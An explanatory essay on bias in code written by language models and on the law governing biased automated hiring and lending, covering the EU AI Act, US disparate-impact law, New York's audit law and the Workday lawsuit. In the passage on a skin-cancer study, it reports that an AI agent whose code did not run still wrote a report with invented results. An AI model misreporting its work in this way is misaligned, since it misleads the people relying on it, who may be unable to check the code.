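Language models often write biased code. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave four older models 343 tasks, such as writing a function that decides whether someone is suited to journalism. Depending on the model, 28% to 61% of the working programs gave different answers when only a personal trait changed. Some of those traits, such as education, might matter to a real employer, so the overall rates may overstate the problem. For race alone, the rates were 4% to 19%.

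Rules like "reject transgender applicants" are at least easy to see in code. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, asked ten language models, including GPT-5 Mini, to write code that trains a prediction model, for example to judge creditworthiness, and let them choose which columns of data to use. On average they included a given sensitive trait, such as race or sex, about 88% of the time, compared with 59% when they wrote simple if-then rules. The models were selective about columns. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89% of the sensitive traits but only 11% of irrelevant ones such as favourite colour.

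Including a trait doesn't prove that the trained model will be unfair, and it can sometimes make the model fairer. But in a sample that Bui and colleagues checked by hand, none of the programs used the trait to improve fairness. They fed it to the model with all the other inputs, which is legally risky in lending or hiring.

Telling the model to be fair does not reliably reduce bias. When Rabbi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to think step by step and ensure fairness, the share of biased programs rose from 61% to 73%. In a team of AI agents with separate roles, such as architect and tester, adding a fairness instruction to every role raised the share from 24.5% to 31.1%. They compare this increase to people leaving a problem for each other to solve. That comparison is doubtful because they ran each version only once, and a difference of that size could be chance. Giving the instruction to the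 developer agent alone also raised the share, to 30.5%, so spreading the instruction across roles can't be the whole explanation.

Separate review worked better. Rabbi and colleagues added agents that decided in advance which traits the code could use, then checked and rewrote it. Over three rounds of checking, the share of biased programs fell from 48.4% to 16.9%. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) likewise found Gemini useful for assisting human reviewers, with 96% recall and 84% precision. But *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Chen, Tang and Storer, 2026) found widespread bias in code from GPT-4o and Gemini despite four attempted remedies, one of which used several agents.

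Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, found that when nine open models reasoned before answering, the average share of biased programs they wrote fell from 64% to 40%. Qwen3-32B's share fell from 56% to 7%. However, the four models that improved most also wrote much worse code when they reasoned, according to an automatic quality check. In the other five, whose code quality held steady or rose, the average share of biased programs fell only from 61% to 56%. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from broken code in which the researchers' software could not find a biased rule. One model reasoned that it should be careful not to disadvantage anyone, then wrote a rule that gave men an extra point.

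The newest model named as writing code in these studies is GPT-5 Mini, from 2025, so the rates may not hold for the best models of December 2026. Whatever the rates are now, whoever uses the code can still test it, unlike the people it is used to judge. Testing may also take less work than before, because a language model can write a paired test in seconds.

Somebody still has to run the test and check the result. Richter and colleagues asked two AI agents, based on OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1, to use a set of skin photographs to build a system for detecting cancer. When the request included "Be fair towards skin tone", one agent's programs never read the column that recorded skin tone. More technical instructions led it to measure fairness and try to improve it, but the resulting systems often performed close to chance for patients with the darkest skin. In some runs none of the agent's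 code worked, yet it wrote a report with invented results. A dermatologist who could not read the code would have had little chance of noticing that the results were invented.

The companies that sell coding models are better able to notice recurring flaws in the code their models write, since they can test the same request thousands of times. They also have more reason to look, because a flaw from one model can end up in the hiring screens of many employers, even if those employers never bought the same screen.

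## What does the law require of those who build and use these systems?

The law places nearly all its duties on organisations, not on the programmers who work for them. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a company that recruited English tutors online, because its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had discovered this when, after being rejected, she sent the same application with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Somebody had written the age limits into the program, but the EEOC sued only the business. Britain's Equality Act is one exception, because it can make employees personally liable for discrimination they commit at work.

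iTutorGroup was accused under a law against discriminatory decisions. Such laws forbid a result and leave each organisation to work out how to avoid it. A company that never tests its software doesn't break them as long as the software treats people lawfully. Some newer laws instead order organisations to test for bias, keep records or tell people that software is judging them. A company can obey all of those orders and still discriminate.

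A general duty can also require testing. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty that binds British public bodies by using live facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court found a breach even though nobody had proved that the software was biased. It also held that the developer's refusal to disclose its training data did not excuse the police.

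The table lists the main laws covered here, as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | What it requires | Who must comply | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Title VII | No discrimination in employment, including unjustified disparate impact | Employers and their agents | In force, but federal agencies now read it narrowly |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Examine data for bias and reduce it | Developers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
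| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly audit of hiring tools, with published results | Employers and employment agencies | In force since 2023 |
| California employment rules | No discrimination by automated systems; records | Employers and their agents | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois employment law | No discriminatory use of AI; notice | Employers | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | No defence that AI made the decision | Employers | In force since October 2026 |
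| Colorado's replacement AI law | Notice, records and human review | Developers and deployers | Applies from 2027 |

### The European Union's AI Act

European directives have long banned direct and indirect discrimination at work. But a rejected applicant must first produce facts that suggest discrimination, which is hard if the only evidence is inside an employer's software. The AI Act of 2024 gives developers duties that apply before anyone complains. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and some police and court work.

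Under Article 10, the developer of a high-risk system must examine its training and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The developer must then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. Developers must also examine their assumptions about what the data measure. This duty covers mistakes like the American hospital software's use of medical bills to measure illness.

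Article 10 sets no maximum gap between groups and does not specify whether to use equal selection rates, equal error rates or another fairness standard, so the developer has to choose.

Deployers have lighter duties than developers. They must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes on the developer's duties.

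These rules were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

The delay will last longer for some systems. A developer that lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring screen in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. This gives developers a reason to release products early and change them as little as possible. How much retraining counts as a significant change will be very important. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they have changed.

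### Permission to use sensitive data

European data protection law restricts the use of information about race, health, religion and sexual orientation, which has made some companies reluctant to test for bias. Age and sex are not on this restricted list. The AI Act originally made an exception only for developers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation replaced this exception with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the developers of other systems. An employer that knows its applicants' ethnicity can now rely on the exception, which is useful because the developer of its hiring software often lacks this information.

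The conditions are strict. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also:

- replace names and other direct identifiers with codes, or protect people's identities in a similar way
- control and record who has access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
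- record why it needed them

An employer may have the data on ethnicity while the developer has the expertise to test for bias, and the rule against sharing the data with other parties seems to prevent the employer from sending it to the developer. The employer could instead run the developer's test on its own computers and return only the totals for each group.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that Article 4a permits testing for bias but doesn't require it. Article 10 will require developers of high-risk systems to look for bias. Article 4a is already in force, so they can start testing before that duty begins.

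Companies also need to know what counts as enough testing. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. DLA Piper explains that once the EU has listed such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A draft does not create this presumption, so until the final version appears, developers have to interpret words like "appropriate" for themselves.

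The 2026 regulation also affects systems built from several companies' products. If another company takes over the legal role of developer, the original developer must provide documentation, disclose known limitations and give reasonable access for testing. This addresses part of the problem of many hands, because a company that builds a CV screen on another company's model cannot test it properly without this help.

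The regulation weakened the Act's rule on staff training. Developers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A reminder did little for the engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, so the weaker training rule is probably a smaller loss than the delay to Article 10.

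### American employment law since 1971

The American law of disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for some jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the work well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled the requirements unlawful under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the law covered the consequences of an employer's practices as well as the motive.

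In 1989 the court made these cases harder to win by requiring workers to identify the particular practice that caused a gap and to prove that the employer's justification was inadequate. Congress reversed the second requirement in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote disparate impact into the statute. A case now has three steps, which the invented hiring screen can illustrate.

1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The screen selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap far too large to be chance.
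2. The employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It might present evidence that people who score well on the screen do better work.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The screen with the same accuracy and an impact ratio of 0.82 would be a candidate.

The first step could be difficult with a trained model, since a thousand inputs may contribute to one score. But under the 1991 Act, a court can treat a whole decision process as a single practice if nobody can separate its parts for analysis. A bad label should matter most at the second step, because an employer that shows only that its screen predicts past managers' choices has not shown that it predicts good work.

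### The Justice Department's opinion

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued the June 2026 opinion that found the 1978 hiring guidelines unconstitutional. The office argues that almost every hiring requirement has unequal effects on some group, so an employer who fears being sued over those effects has a reason to balance its staff by race. The Constitution bans racial discrimination by the government, and the office argues that the government therefore cannot pressure employers to discriminate either.

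Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city had too little evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

The office wants courts to use disparate impact only to expose practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination, though it did not ask for its removal from the statute. It would change each of the three steps. At the start of a case, applicants would have to allege specific facts about what caused the gap. Employers would need only a rational business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. An alternative would have to be just as effective, including in cost, and applicants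 would lose if its equal effectiveness was reasonably debatable.

The office's reading would make an automated screen much easier to defend. Under the 1978 federal guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact may need a validation study, and the office counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one common type of study. Under the office's reading, an employer could probably justify a screen by giving a plausible reason to think that the scores relate to the job.

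The opinion also affects mitigation, because the office considers even a race-neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that chose between two equally accurate models by comparing their racial gaps could therefore be accused of discrimination, even if no applicant's score depended on race. This is hard to reconcile with the third step, which penalises employers who refuse an equally good alternative with less impact. Correcting a bad label would be safer, because the employer can say that it wanted to measure ability properly.

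Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a reply on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because its text has always covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They add that the office relied heavily on an opinion in *Ricci* that only one justice signed, and that disparate impact is one of the few legal reasons employers have to check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers.

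The critics have the better argument about the statute as it stands. Congress set out the three steps in 1991 without requiring evidence of a hidden motive, and the workers in *Griggs* won even though the lower courts had found no such motive. The office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect. Its constitutional argument is harder to dismiss. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court adopted a similarly narrow reading of a voting rights law that also refers to discriminatory results, and it could do the same for employment law.

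On 30 June the EEOC withdrew two documents, both nearly 40 years old, on how employers could lawfully run voluntary affirmative action plans. Its separate plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines is at an earlier stage. Neither the opinion nor these withdrawals change Title VII. Husch Blackwell explains that the opinion does not bind federal courts, that private plaintiffs can still sue, and that states can enforce their own laws. Employers who relied on the opinion and stopped validating their tests could lose in court. But applicants can no longer expect much help from the EEOC, which has the investigators and the power to demand records.

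Outside employment, people can't always sue over disparate impact. Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money, bans only intentional discrimination, so the rules against disparate impact came from agencies' own regulations. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed its disparate-impact rules, which applied to the organisations it funds, including many police forces.

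### Lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by lenders, but Congress never wrote disparate impact into the Act as it did into employment law. Regulators added it through their own rules, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove it. A change of government can therefore alter the law on credit more easily than the law on employment.

Lenders still have reasons to test. Home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under that law. However, the Court required claimants to show that the lender's policy caused a statistical gap, not just that the gap exists. A lender that refuses credit must also give specific reasons, so the programmer must be able to extract them from the model.

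States can act too. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the attorney general of Massachusetts. One of Earnest's models had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

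### Colorado, California, Illinois and Connecticut

Colorado came closest to turning a programmer's moral duty into a general legal duty for companies. Its 2024 law would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess important systems every year. Legislators postponed the law, then repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, which applies from 2027, is based on notice, records and human review. A company can do all three without comparing results between groups, although Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

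California employment rules in force since October 2025 instead let a court consider whether an employer tested an automated system for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. The court can also consider a lack of testing. This gives employers some reason to test, but an employer that finds a serious gap and ignores it creates evidence against itself. Employers must also keep data from automated decisions for four years, which gives a rejected applicant's lawyer records to examine.

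Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally, and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it for employment decisions. The law specifically forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, a rule that is easy to check but covers only one proxy.

Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, it prevents employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. Employers elsewhere would also be unwise to rely on this defence, because Title VII has no exception for decisions made by software.

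### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the best-known attempt to make bias audits compulsory. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have had the tool independently audited within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

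The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool produces a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The audit does not cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

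Using the median can also make a tool look better than it is. In the earlier example of two bell curves half a standard deviation apart, about 60% of group A and 40% of group B score above the median if the groups are the same size. The published ratio is therefore 0.67, even at an employer whose high cut-off gives a true ratio of 0.34.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. But a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The rules cover only tools that replace human judgment or outweigh everything else in the decision, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An employer can avoid the audit by concluding that its recruiters have the final say, and outsiders cannot check whether that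 is true.

The city did not check much either. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of its enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, unsurprisingly, since a rejected candidate who never got a notice would have had no reason to suspect that an audit was missing. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but they won't deter companies if officials don't find the violations.

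The New York figures are good evidence that an audit law does little when employers decide whether it covers them and officials wait for complaints. They are much weaker evidence on whether audits reduce bias, because the investigators counted documents and did not measure hiring decisions.

### Can applicants sue the company that made the software?

An employer can be sued over the software it uses, but the developer may be the only company that knows how the software works. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued a developer, Workday, whose software handles job applications for thousands of employers. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system without getting one, and he alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

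Mobley had to explain why discrimination laws written for employers applied to Workday, a software company. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* lists his three theories: Workday was an employment agency, an agent of employers or an indirect employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency theory because nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates for employers, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

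She accepted the second. The law covers an employer's agents, and Workday's customers had allegedly handed its software the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The judge stressed that the software did not merely apply criteria the employers had set. A developer whose program only checks for a driving licence because the employer asked for one would therefore be in a stronger position than one whose model determines what makes a good candidate.

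Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC supported Mobley at that stage and cited its guidance on AI and adverse impact, which it later deleted. Developers had already faced similar claims over housing. In 2024 SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle a suit alleging that its scores harmed Black and Hispanic renters who used housing vouchers.

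In May 2025 Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) as a group. Her order describes Workday's Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it recommends nobody, but she thought that an applicant with a "low" label could count as having been denied a recommendation. Although applicants had different qualifications and some employers relied on the tools more than others, the court could decide for the whole group whether the tools had a disparate impact by age. At this stage she needed only plausible allegations, so the order did not find that Workday had discriminated.

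The age claim has an advantage after the Justice Department's opinion, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination law aside. But appeals courts in other parts of the country have ruled that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law.

In the next major ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Lin held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants in other states, since Workday had allegedly designed and run its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable for theirs. That would make it harder for a developer to avoid liability by blaming the employers who bought its product.

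She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by using proxies such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it. In Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday responds that its technology considers only job qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability, and that it tests its products rigorously. Its statement about qualifications doesn't answer the claim about proxies.

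Workday's tests might answer that question, but the plaintiffs may never see them. Law360 reports that a judge ruled the company's bias-testing data protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential. The ruling may encourage companies to test, since they can do so without giving opponents the results. It also lets them say publicly that they have tested while keeping the evidence private. A company would normally have to disclose the tests if it wanted to use them in its defence.

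On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In one filing, Workday opposes proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which it says could include millions of people. In the other, it seeks to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

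Workday's best argument is that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people. Each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features. If most of the group never got a score, they have little in common with those who did. Workday also says that employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately.

Workday also makes a weaker argument. It says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers have turned them down, so rejections would be expected from both groups. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants by age, with and without the feature.

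The evidence now available may not allow that comparison. The data Workday handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Workday is right that this leaves a gap in the plaintiffs' case. But if developers could defeat claims because nobody had recorded the protected trait, they would have good reason never to record it. The plaintiffs might still estimate ages from graduation dates. Another court allowed this in an age case against Google, but only to decide whom to notify.

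Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, each applicant will have to sue alone, and few people could afford experts to analyse a hiring model over one lost job.
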